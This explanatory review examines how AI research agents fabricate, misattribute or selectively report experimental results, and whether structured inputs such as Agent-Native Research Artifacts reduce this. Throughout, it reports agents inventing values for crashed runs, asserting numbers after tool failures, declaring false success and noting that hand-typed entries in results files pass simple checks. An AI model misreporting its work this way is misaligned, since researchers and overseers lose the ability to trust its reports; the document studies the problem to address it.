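# Fabricated results from AI research agents, and whether structured inputs reduce them

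## What counts as a fabricated result, and what a structured input is

An AI research agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can use tools to open files, write and run code, and search the web. With little human help, it can read earlier papers, run experiments and write a report on the results of a small research project. Some of these reports include results that no experiment produced. For example, a table may list an accuracy, to one decimal place, that no program computed.

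One possible remedy is to give the agent structured input, which is research material divided into labelled parts that it can open one by one: a list of claims, a file of settings, the code, and the result tables. Scientific papers are continuous prose, so an agent that needs one setting or number has to find it in a paragraph, if the paper reports it at all. It seems plausible that an agent that can look values up would invent fewer of them. Testing this requires narrower definitions of "invent" and "structured" than their ordinary meanings.

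### A small task from start to finish

Suppose a paper describes a new way to train a program that recognises objects in photographs, and a scientist asks an agent whether the method also helps on a second, smaller collection of photographs. The agent has to train the program five times in the standard way and five times with the new method, each time from a different random starting point (a "seed"), and report the average accuracy on a set of test photographs.

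The agent first reads the paper, which omits one setting, the weight decay, a penalty that keeps the program's internal numbers small during training. The agent needs a value, and a guess is legitimate if the agent discloses it in its report. The guess becomes an invention when the agent attributes the value to the paper.

Next the agent writes the code, where a made-up value can be harder to notice. Suppose the photographs fail to download, and the agent adds a few lines that substitute random images so that it can test the rest of the program. If those lines stay in, later runs compute accuracies on the random images. A cruder version is a line that returns 80.0 whenever the evaluation crashes.

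Then the agent runs the code. All five standard runs finish. Two of the runs with the new method run out of memory.

| Seed | Standard training, test accuracy (%) | New method, test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 79.0 | crashed |
| 5 | 79.3 | crashed |
| Average | 78.8 | 79.2 (three runs) |

The program saves each accuracy to a results file, which is part of the run record (the logs, result files and code that an agent's work leaves behind). Entries in the run record can also be fabricated. An agent that can run code can type a line directly into the results file, and that line looks just like the ones the program wrote.

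Finally, the agent writes the report. The task calls for a five-run average, but two runs crashed, so there are only three results. An honest agent would report an average of 79.2 over three runs, mention the two crashes, and add that a lead of 0.4 points means little when single runs range from 78.1 to 80.5.

### Four different faults

A *fabricated result* is a reported result that no experiment or computation produced. In the example, the agent fills the two empty cells with 81.0 and 81.4. The five-run average then comes to 80.0, and the lead over standard training grows from 0.4 to 1.2 points. The 80.0 is also fabricated, even though the arithmetic is right, because no run produced two of its five inputs.

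*Confabulation* means filling a gap with plausible invented content, with no claim about intent. The word describes how the content came about, whereas "fabricated result" describes what ended up in the report, so some content is both and some is only one. If the agent produced 81.0 and 81.4 simply because the table had empty cells, the numbers are both confabulated and fabricated results. But the agent might also write that it used a weight decay of 0.0005 "as in the original paper" when it has invented only the value's origin. This is confabulation but not a fabricated result, because 0.0005 may well be the value in the code.

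A *misattributed result* is a value that some run produced but that the report gives for the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, during training the program also measured its accuracy on a separate set of photographs kept for tuning, and the log for seed 3 shows 82.7 there, but the agent reports 82.7 as the test accuracy. The distinction comes from Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Beyond fabrication*, describes a real case in which an agent's paper reported 0.1000 as the result for a sensor encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting, and human annotators marked the claim as having the wrong source. Merely searching the files for 0.1000 would not have revealed the error.

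*Selective reporting* means reporting real results picked because they look good, without disclosing how the agent picked them. Here the agent writes that the new method reaches 80.5, which it did on seed 3, and compares that with the standard average of 78.8. Both numbers are real and belong to the runs they describe, but the comparison is misleading because it sets the best of three runs against an average of five.

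Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose the agent reports 79.2 but calls it an average over five runs. The number has a source, but the five-run experiment never took place. Someone checking each number would probably call this misattributed, while someone auditing the whole paper would record that the agent claimed work it never did. Both descriptions are fair, so the two people will count different numbers of fabrications. The accuracies on random images are also hard to classify, because a program did compute them. "Fabricated" seems the better word there, since no experiment on the photographs took place.

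Calling a result fabricated also claims more than a checker can observe. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label a number "not found" when it has no supporting entry in the available files, but they don't treat this as a finding of fabrication, because the agent may have computed the value and never saved it. They accept only machine-written result files as evidence, and exclude the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, so that an agent's own prose can't count as support for its claims. This rule cannot detect a line that the agent typed into the results file by hand.

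### The official definition, and why intent drops out

For human scientists in the United States, the standard definitions come from the Office of Research Integrity, which defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". It defines falsification as manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the research record misrepresents the research. The invented 81.0 and 81.4 fit the wording of fabrication. Reporting 80.5 without mentioning the other two runs is closer to falsification by omission.

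Neither definition mentions a state of mind, which matters later, when an institution decides whether somebody committed misconduct. ORI is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose current rules, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), apply to allegations that institutions receive from January 2026 onwards. A finding of misconduct under these rules requires that the act departed significantly from accepted practice, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the allegation is more likely than not true. Recklessness means "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Honest error does not count as misconduct.

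The accused in such a case is an individual. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, takes the same approach to AI in a notice published with ORI staff. NIH (2026) applies the test of intent to researchers who use the tools, and says it may look into situations such as someone generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way. A scientist who published the agent's 81.0 and 81.4 as measurements could therefore face an inquiry, and much would depend on what the scientist knew about the agent's reliability. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, the legal scholar Kayte Spector-Bagdady warns of a potential rise in "unintentional fabrication" through generative AI and gives this as one reason to set standards in advance. Unintentional fabrication may well not lead to a finding under the misconduct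 rules, but it is the ordinary kind when agents fabricate results.

For the agent itself, it makes sense to keep the definition of fabrication and drop the test of intent. The files can show whether a run produced 81.0, but not why the agent wrote it. A system trained to produce plausible text can put a likely number in an empty cell with no aim of misleading anyone, and another might do it to make the task look complete, but the two tables would be identical. The agent's own explanation would be more generated text and deserves the same doubt. Intent is hard to determine even in people, and in May 2026 ORI released a separate guidance document on how to determine a respondent's state of mind.

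If the definition leaves out intent, a count of fabricated results combines cases with different causes, so the count alone isn't enough to choose a remedy. Closing gaps in the input should help if an agent fabricates results to fill them, but a better file format doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if complete-looking reports score well.

Invented references need separate treatment because the official definition covers data and results, and a citation is not obviously either. Under NIH's May 2026 notice, non-existent, AI-generated references could constitute data fabrication. ORI then released guidance for misconduct proceedings that involve generative AI. According to a summary by the consultancy Ankura, *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, an invented citation may fall outside the definition unless the references are themselves the data, as they can be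 in a literature review. The narrower reading suits the study of agents better, because an invented reference can be caught by looking for the cited paper, while catching an invented measurement requires looking for the run.

### Three things called structured

In a structured input, each claim, setting or result has its own label and its own place. Converting a paper to a more convenient file format does not give it this structure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, built a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to existing papers. They converted each original paper from PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format, because a PDF can hinder comprehension. The agent gets cleaner text, but it is still prose, with the claims and settings in the same paragraphs as before. People use "structured" for at least three kinds of material.

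A structured description of someone else's research is given to the agent instead of the paper or alongside it. The main example is the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a file format that Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. It splits a piece of research into logic, code, exploration history and evidence. In the photograph task, such a description could include a settings file that lists the weight decay, so the agent would not have to guess it. It could not describe the two crashed runs, because they had not happened yet.

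A structured record of the agent's own results is built from the run record and labels each value with its method, seed, set of photographs and metric. In the example, 82.7 would be labeled as a result on the tuning photographs, so it would be harder to mistake for a test result. A crashed run gets an entry marked as failed, whereas an ordinary output folder might just have a file missing. The agent then writes its report from this record. The format doesn't force the agent to copy values from the record, though a developer could build a system that does. Liu and colleagues also describe a background process, the Live Research Manager, that builds a record of this sort from the conversation between a researcher and an agent, and tags each event with its origin, such as the user or the AI.

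A structured task specification sets out what the agent must do. In *Into the Unknown*, it contains the research direction, which parts of the original experiment the agent must keep fixed and which it may vary, the conditions for success, the required deliverables, the computing resources and the rules of conduct. One rule is that numbers in the finished paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The specification therefore forbids fabrication but does not supply any of the agent's results, so its effect depends on whether the agent follows the rule. It may also encourage fabrication, because an agent required to report a five-run average will be missing two results if two runs crash.

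When one agent reads another's record of its work, that record becomes a description of someone else's research. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because a format that helps an agent understand a finished project may not help it report its own work in progress.

### The question, and what it takes to answer it

Each of these three inputs could lower the rate of fabricated results or only the rate of other errors. Suppose an agent working from prose reports 100 numbers, of which 70 are correct, 20 misattributed and 10 fabricated. With structured input it again reports 100, of which 85 are correct, 5 misattributed and 10 fabricated. Errors have fallen by half, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would call the format a success, even though the agent fabricated as many numbers as before. An agent can also fabricate fewer numbers without getting more of them right,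 for example by learning to leave cells blank.

The fabrication rate also depends on whether it is counted per number or per report. If a single report contains 100 numbers and one is invented, the rate is 1% per number but 100% per report.

A fair comparison has to keep the information the same and change only its form. This is hard because a structured description may well include settings and failed attempts that the paper leaves out. If the agent then invents less, the reason may be the extra information, which might have helped just as much as an additional paragraph in the paper.

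One way researchers count fabricated results is through a reproduction study, in which an agent must obtain a published result again from the paper, its code or both. Researchers can compare the agent's result with the published number, but the agent can also copy that number. If it reports the number as the outcome of a rerun that never took place, the result is fabricated, even though the number is genuine in the original paper.

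An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's work against written criteria. The judge in Lee and colleagues' benchmark receives the agent's paper, code and logs and answers a list of narrow questions about them. A judge can read far more files than a human reviewer would, but its verdicts are also generated text, so they can be wrong too. A failing grade for "integrity" may reflect any of the four faults, or a mismatch between the paper and the code that involves no wrong number.

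A provenance check tests whether a reported value comes from the run it is said to describe. It is stricter than searching the files for the value. The 82.7 from the tuning photographs passes a search but fails a provenance check. The invented 81.4 fails both, unless the agent also typed it into the results file, where a search would find it.

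## Why agents invent results, and which causes structure could remove

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why agents invent results. The source may leave out a detail the agent needs. An experiment may fail while the report is still due. In a long project, earlier work can drop out of the model's context window. The agent may have the right evidence and ignore it. Training and grading may reward giving any answer over admitting failure.

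The benefit of structured input depends on how much each of these causes contributes, and nobody has measured that. The evidence is mostly case studies of research agents and experiments on simpler tool-using agents, and much of it concerns errors that resemble fabrication but don't quite meet the definition.

### The source leaves out a detail

In the photograph example, the paper omitted the weight decay, so the agent had to choose a value. Such gaps are common in published papers, and researchers have counted them.

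Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, ran into the problem when they tried to automate four machine-learning projects from idea to paper. Six agents handled stages such as forming hypotheses and planning experiments, and the coding assistant Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science 2025 accepted, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring failure modes:

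- Bias toward training data: the agent falls back on popular tools and settings that it saw in training, against its instructions.
- Implementation drift: when the planned method proves difficult, the agent replaces it with a simpler one.
- Memory and context problems: the agent loses track of earlier decisions and finished work.
- Overexcitement: the agent declares success despite obvious failure.
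- Lack of domain knowledge: the agent can't make judgments that an experienced researcher would find routine.
- Weak scientific taste: the agent designs experiments that can't settle the question, such as one with a single random seed.

They link the lack of domain knowledge to how scientists write papers, which present a polished final configuration and omit the know-how behind it. In one case the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below established benchmarks. A settings file would have supplied a missing weight decay, but it probably wouldn't have included an instruction to stop when the baseline performed that badly.

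An agent can also have a detail and not use it. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for a cloud computing service, despite having current documentation and explicit instructions. Trehan and Chopra tried giving it the instructions for specific libraries only when it was about to run the experiment. Even then, when an error occurred, the model often attributed it to the libraries and returned to the versions it knew from training. So structure can remove the need to guess a setting, but some settings will still be wrong because the agent doesn't use the information it was given.

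### An experiment fails and the report is still due

In the photograph example, two of the five runs with the new method crashed, and the agent filled the empty cells. This looks like bluffing under pressure, but experiments with deliberately broken tools suggest that whether the agent notices the failure also matters a great deal.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool fail along the way. Over 2,100 runs, between 6% and 26% ended in what they call fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, depending on the model. The type of failure made a larger difference than the model did:

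| What went wrong | Correct answer (%) | Fabricated answer (%) | Honest failure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool returned only part of the data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Tool returned garbled output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Tool demanded a login | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| System denied permission | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Kaynar and colleagues call the main mechanism "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data as valid and bases its answer on them. In support, they report that agents fabricated results in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried three times or more. But partial data never produce a visible failure, so all those runs fall into the low-retry group, which weakens the comparison. When the system plainly denied access, the fabrication rate was 11–15% however often the agent retried. So retrying doesn't seem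 to protect much against fabrication, but a visible error does.

Their count also includes errors that a stricter definition would leave out. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned half of the rows. The result was misattributed, since the agent had correctly computed the sum for half the data but presented it as the sum for all of it.

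Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide with a simpler test. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for an exact value, such as an account balance, and ensured the tool never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value without warning or blamed a policy or limitation that didn't exist. Under a prompt resembling those in deployed products, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.

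The remedy was a single sentence in the prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering. It cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% across all types of failure. Of 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. The model could evidently recognise most of these failures once it had to classify them. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents cannot complete, also links a structured policy for reporting evidence with far fewer unsupported claims. Both remedies structure what the model writes, whereas a structured input would have to make the failure visible in what the model reads.

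Research agents sometimes notice a failure and produce a number anyway. In one case from *Crucible* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry research tasks, the software rejected four of an agent's eight planned calculations. The agent recognised that the remaining results were insufficient, but it estimated the missing energy by scaling a correction from another shape of the same molecule and submitted 4.50 kcal/mol, twice the reference value. In other studies, agents invented output files for simulations that had failed.

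Trehan and Chopra saw agents change the experiment. One training run hit a time limit after only 1% of its steps, so the agent rewrote the program to use a simpler method. If the paper then described the original method, it would attribute its results to an experiment that the agent never completed.

A results record that marks crashed runs as failed should help an agent notice failures it would otherwise miss, but only if the program that writes the record detects them. If the photographs never download and the code substitutes random images, all five runs finish normally and the record lists them as successful.

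### Earlier work drops out of the context

A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long project fills the window, many agent systems "compact" the older text by replacing it with a summary, which may lose an accuracy score recorded on the first day. An agent that later needs the score can reopen the results file or make up a plausible number.

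Trehan and Chopra's agents often failed to look things up. The coding agent made up new hyperparameters (settings such as the weight decay) instead of consulting the plan, so it was unclear which conditions an experiment had used. It also misremembered functions it had written earlier, which led to mismatched metric calculations. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes similar trouble in two much larger projects, where the models had almost unlimited computation. The context deteriorated during compaction, and the agents could no longer use some of their instructions effectively.

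Trehan and Chopra's fixes were a shared settings file and a log of completed work and decisions at the end of each session, which together form a simple structured record. They found the logs helpful, but the number of files grew until managing them became a problem. The agents also didn't reliably follow the instruction to consult the settings file. An agent that has forgotten a value may not detect that it needs to check the file.

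Who writes the record also matters. Trehan and Chopra traced some false claims of success to an evaluation step that read the agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs. The false claims would have passed just as easily if those summaries had been divided into labelled fields.

Neither study counts how often forgetting led to an invented result. The connection is plausible, but the evidence so far is limited to these observations of agents choosing new settings and mixing up old ones.

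### The evidence is at hand and the agent ignores it

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 agent runs across eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and watching for colour changes. The researchers used a language model to label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and mark how the steps depended on each other.

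In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent obtained a result at some point and continued without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in only 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it. On a sample of 25 runs, the labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time.

The 68% is the share of runs in which the agents ignored evidence, not the share with false or fabricated results. They ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on routine workflow tasks such as setting up a molecular simulation, which were also the tasks they handled best. Some tool output probably needs no response. The rate was lower, at 60%, on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, but ignoring a result there is more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion. The models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are also no longer the strongest available.

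To test whether better material would help, the same study's researchers gave the agent part of the record of an earlier successful attempt, including tool calls and reasoning, before it tried again. On routine tasks, one or two steps from the record raised the success rate. For identifying ions or working out molecular structures, success improved only when the record covered nearly the entire solution. This is some evidence that structured input would help little with such problems, but the researchers varied the amount of material, not its organisation.

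They also report that the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed its tool calls, and both gave it the same research material, so the comparison did not test the effect of structured input.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) is more relevant here because its agents had evidence that was easy to read. They ran experiments to find the fault in a system. In 91% of sessions, they saw a result that distinguished the true fault from an alternative before they gave a diagnosis, yet their accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30. In 97% of these sessions, at least one such result came from changing a single thing. The agents also had time to follow up, running a median of 16 more experiments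 after first seeing such a result. A clearer table seems unlikely to help an agent that has already seen a simple, decisive result and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Agents sometimes defend claims that their own data contradict. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons using the light these particles produce in a simulated detector in ice. Muons produce a sharp initial burst, so one measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within about the first nanosecond. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but the agent explained the result with physics that its own data refuted.

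Three of these agents had measured the share of photons arriving in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst. But electron events contain about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretch the event's duration, so most of the others count as early. Eulig used the same events to compute the share arriving within one nanosecond and found the opposite order, with 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

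The fourth agent came closer to inventing a number. It claimed that geometry spread the muons' light over 10–15 nanoseconds, while its own table gave 6.73. Earlier in the run, it had noticed that the data contradicted a false statement Eulig had planted in its instructions, and had rejected the statement.

Eulig therefore argues that evaluators should score three things separately: whether the result is right, whether the explanation is right, and whether the agent changes its mind when the data require it. Eulig accepts that checking the result against new data takes less work and is enough when people will use the result under the conditions in which they tested it, but scientific claims usually extend further. Eulig proposes deriving a prediction from the agent's explanation and testing it under a condition that the agent didn't use to justify the claim. Together with a recomputation of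 the standard measure, this check flagged all seven cases in the study, though Eulig designed both checks after identifying the cases.

When given only the research question, three of five Claude agents made this kind of error. None of five made it when the instructions defined the correct measure, but they no longer had to discover anything. With a five-step procedure that left out the definition, again none of five Claude agents made the error, but both runs with Google's Gemini models did. In total, Eulig counts three cases in eight Gemini runs. The conference abstract of *Position* gives four, probably because it includes a run that the full paper classifies separately because its result failed when recomputed. Since the numbers are small and only one person classified the runs, Eulig claims only that the error exists and does not estimate how common it is.

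### Training and grading reward an answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent answers because of how people train and test them. Training on a large body of text teaches a model which statements are plausible, which helps little with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The result of an agent's own crashed run is even harder to get right, because it appears nowhere.

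Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way.

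They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 70% confidence, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.)

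This argument concerns single answers. In a long task, an agent has better options than a guess or a blank. If two of its runs crash, it can fix the memory problem and try again, or report only three runs and explain why.

The grader also differs. A quiz has an answer key, so a guess earns credit only if it's correct. Someone grading a research report usually doesn't know what the missing accuracy would have been, so an invented 81.0 earns credit if it looks right. Suppose a complete-looking table earns 1 point, an honest gap earns 0, and a detected invention loses 3 points. Inventing the value then scores higher on average than leaving the gap if the grader catches fewer than a quarter of inventions. Graders who lack the run record may catch very few, so the incentive to invent could be stronger in research reports than in quizzes.

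The experiments with broken tools suggest that bluffing is not the whole explanation. Sethi and colleagues' model was always honest after a reported server error or timeout, and Kaynar and colleagues' agents reported the failure in 78.1% of runs where the system denied permission. If agents had simply learned that any answer is better than none, they should invent results most often in cases like these, when an error makes clear that they have no result.

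Other findings fit the incentive account better. In *Crucible*, agents submitted molecules in 90 of 98 attempts at design tasks that had no solution, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied". Sethi and colleagues found the highest rate of dishonest responses, 24.67%, with the prompt that most firmly required a final answer, though they ran that prompt under a somewhat different procedure. Agents in at least one other system invented ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) in response to reviewers' requests. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training on human approval also made their agents overexcited, as when they called a modest project the "first ever paper" in its field, but they didn't test this.

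Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The same should hold for structured input, which can reduce how often an agent lacks a value but doesn't change which response the grading rewards when a value is missing.

### What structured input should change

The predictions below assume that the grading stays the same and only the form of the research material or the run record changes. They separate failures an agent overlooks from failures it knows about, because the experiments with broken tools gave such different results for the two. A format with many required fields could even increase fabrication, just as requiring a five-run average can when two runs crash.

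| Cause | Effect of structured input | Reason | What would contradict the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The source omits a detail | Removes it, if the original researchers recorded the detail | The agent can look up the value | Agents invent settings just as often with a complete settings file |
| The agent overlooks a failed experiment | Eases it | The record can mark the run as failed, but only if the software detects the failure | Agents report results for runs marked "failed" as often as for runs with missing files |
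| The agent knows that the experiment failed, but must still report a result | Leaves it alone, unless the format accepts "failed" as an entry | The agent already knows that the value is missing | Invention falls although every field still requires a value |
| Earlier work drops out of the context | Eases it | The value remains available, but the agent has to look for it | Invention rises just as steeply with the length of the project when a structured record is available |
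| The agent ignores evidence | Leaves it mostly alone | Agents misjudge even simple, decisive results that they have seen | Agents correct more false claims when the same evidence comes in labelled tables |
| Training and grading reward an answer | Leaves it alone | The same answers still earn the same scores | Agents admit more failures under unchanged grading, even when they have no more information |

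## Can agents answer questions about a paper better from a structured record?

Liu and colleagues asked agents questions about research, giving them either ordinary material, such as a paper and its code, or an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a structured record of the same work. Agents scored 21 percentage points higher with the ARA. However, the ARA contained information that the ordinary papers lacked, and the scores are weak evidence of how often agents invented an answer.

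### What an ARA contains

An ARA is a folder of text and code files. It opens with an index of about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), which lists the other files so that an agent can open only those it needs. The rest of the folder has four layers:

- **Logic:** the problem, the method, the claims and the plan for checking each claim.
- **Code:** the programs, each setting with the reason for it, and the software versions.
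- **Exploration history:** a tree of questions, decisions, experiments and dead ends, where each dead end comes with a lesson.
- **Evidence:** logs and result tables with exact values.

Links between the layers let an agent trace a claim to its numbers. Suppose someone packaged the photograph study as an ARA. The claims file would state that the new method raises test accuracy, describe a result that would refute this, and point to an experiment, E2. The experiments file would describe E2 as five runs of each method and give the expected direction of the result, but no accuracies, because the format allows those only in the evidence layer. Someone who wants an agent to repeat the experiment can withhold that layer so that the agent can't copy the accuracies.

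For existing papers, the artifact is built by a compiler, which is about 480 lines of written instructions for a coding agent. The agent takes any available sources, such as a PDF, code or experiment logs, and removes the narrative. It then writes the logic layer, extracts the settings and code, and reconstructs the exploration history. An automatic check looks for missing fields and broken links and returns any errors for the agent to fix, usually over two or three rounds. This check can confirm that a claim points to an experiment listed in the folder, but not that the compiler copied the numbers correctly.

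One of the compiler's rules could encourage fabrication. It requires every exploration history to contain at least one dead end, with a hypothesis, a reason for the failure and a lesson. The instructions suggest looking for dead ends in ablations and rejected alternatives, and they forbid inventing results. If a paper mentions no failed attempts, the compiler can't follow both rules, and an automatic check of the fields can enforce only the requirement to include a dead end.

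### How much papers leave out

To measure how much agents have to guess, Liu and colleagues used PaperBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Experts had broken each paper's reproduction into small requirements, such as dividing a simulated robot's position coordinates into 32 bins. Of the 8,921 requirements across 23 papers, the PDFs fully specified 45.4%, partly specified 50.2% and omitted 4.4%.

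The papers fully specified 60.6% of the requirements for analysing results, 37.3% for writing code and only 5.4% for obtaining datasets. Missing hyperparameters, like the weight decay in the photograph example, were the most common type of gap and made up 26.2% of the total.

An LLM judge assigned all these labels and had to cite a passage from the PDF for each one. The researchers describe 64% of the labels as high-confidence. The 45.4% figure depends heavily on where the judge drew the line between "fully" and "partly" specified, since half of all requirements were labeled "partly". The count also covers only the PDFs, and 15 of the 23 papers had public code where an agent could have found some of the missing details.

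### The 450-question test

Liu and colleagues then generated 15 questions about each of the 23 PaperBench papers and each of seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems with automatic scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question twice, once from the ARA and once from ordinary material, with a fresh context each time. For PaperBench, the ordinary material was the PDF and any public code. The RE-Bench tasks have no published papers, so the agent received the official solution's code and a paper-like description of the solution written by a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 graded each answer as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

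The questions fell into three categories. On facts that the paper should contain, such as a reported accuracy or the reason for a design choice, agents scored 95.6% with the ARA and 80.8% without it. On configuration details, they scored 92.6% with the ARA and 67.8% without it. On failed attempts, which the researchers asked about only for RE-Bench, they scored 81.4% with the ARA and 15.7% without it. The table splits the first category by benchmark because the ordinary material differed so much between the two benchmarks. Its last column shows the difference in accuracy multiplied by the number of questions.

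| Questions | Number | ARA (%) | Ordinary material (%) | Extra points with ARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts, PaperBench | 230 | 96.7 | 89.8 | 16 |
| Facts, RE-Bench | 70 | 92.1 | 51.4 | 28 |
| Configuration details, PaperBench | 115 | 92.6 | 67.8 | 29 |
| Failed attempts, RE-Bench | 35 | 81.4 | 15.7 | 23 |
| All | 450 | 93.7 | 72.4 | 96 |

Only 16 of the 96 extra points come from questions about real papers whose answers should have been in the PDF. On these questions, which are the test's closest comparison of a structured record with prose, the ARA leads by 7 percentage points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers drew some of the questions from the ARAs.

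In the other three groups, the ARA contained extra information. For PaperBench, the compiler received the experts' list of requirements as well as the paper and code. That list includes many settings the papers omit, and the configuration questions followed it. For RE-Bench, the compiler received transcripts of earlier agents' attempts, including the failures, while the paper-like description left out much of the technical detail. The ARA's structure may well have helped too, for example by gathering settings scattered through the code, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the extra information.

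A structured record can also make information harder to find. An entry in the ARA project's own exploration history describes a version in which additions to the artifact had lowered the score on questions about failed attempts. The score stayed at 57.5% even after the researchers cut the code layer by about two thirds. According to the entry, around 200 extra lines in that layer can be enough to stop an agent from finding the failure records. Judging by this entry, the researchers adjusted the format while watching the score, in which case the final 81.4% may be somewhat optimistic for new material.

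### Why a higher score doesn't mean less invention

If a question asks for a setting that the paper omits, an agent gets zero whether it says the setting is missing or invents a value. An agent that misreads a table also gets zero. The 21-point lead is therefore compatible with a large drop in invented answers or with no drop.

On questions about failed attempts, where the lead was largest, invention seems to have played only a small part. Liu and colleagues report that agents without the ARA gave up on most of these questions and returned short, empty answers, using 58,000 tokens per question compared with 139,000 for agents with the ARA. An agent should abstain like this when its material doesn't contain the answer.

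The test included 26 unanswerable questions, for which the correct response was to abstain. Agents scored 24 out of 26 points (92.3%) on these with the ARA and 22.5 (86.5%) without it. This difference is too small to show that the format reduced invention. There was also little room for improvement, because agents with ordinary material already abstained on most of these questions.

### A shorter record that helps weak models

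In *Knows*, Yu and Wang (2026) tested a record that contained less than the paper. Their "sidecar" is a small file that accompanies the PDF and lists the paper's main statements, the evidence for them, and typed relations such as "supported by" or "limited by". Most sidecars in the study had about seven statements. Six models used either the PDF or the sidecar to answer 140 questions about 20 classic papers from 14 disciplines. The papers ranged from 579 to 198,000 words.

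| Model | Accuracy with PDF (%) | Accuracy with sidecar (%) | Fewer input tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 19 | 47 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25 | 67 | 29 |
| MiMO-V2-Flash | 76 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 54 | 63 |
| MiMO-V2-Pro | 85 | 71 | 86 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51 | 61 | 70 |

The two small models gained 29 and 42 percentage points, probably in large part because the sidecar was short. They could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, which left out the later parts of a long PDF, and they often produced garbled text instead of an answer. Their average gain was 8 points on papers under 2,000 words and 57 points on papers over 20,000. The four larger models ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 10. Their main benefit was using 63–86% fewer tokens.

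Yu and Wang also removed parts of the sidecar to see which ones mattered. Across 15 papers and four models, accuracy was 59% with either the PDF or the full sidecar. It fell to 58% without the relations, 57% without the evidence and 52% with only the statements. The relations, which are typed links between claims and evidence, therefore contributed very little to answering questions, although they can still help someone trace an answer to its source.

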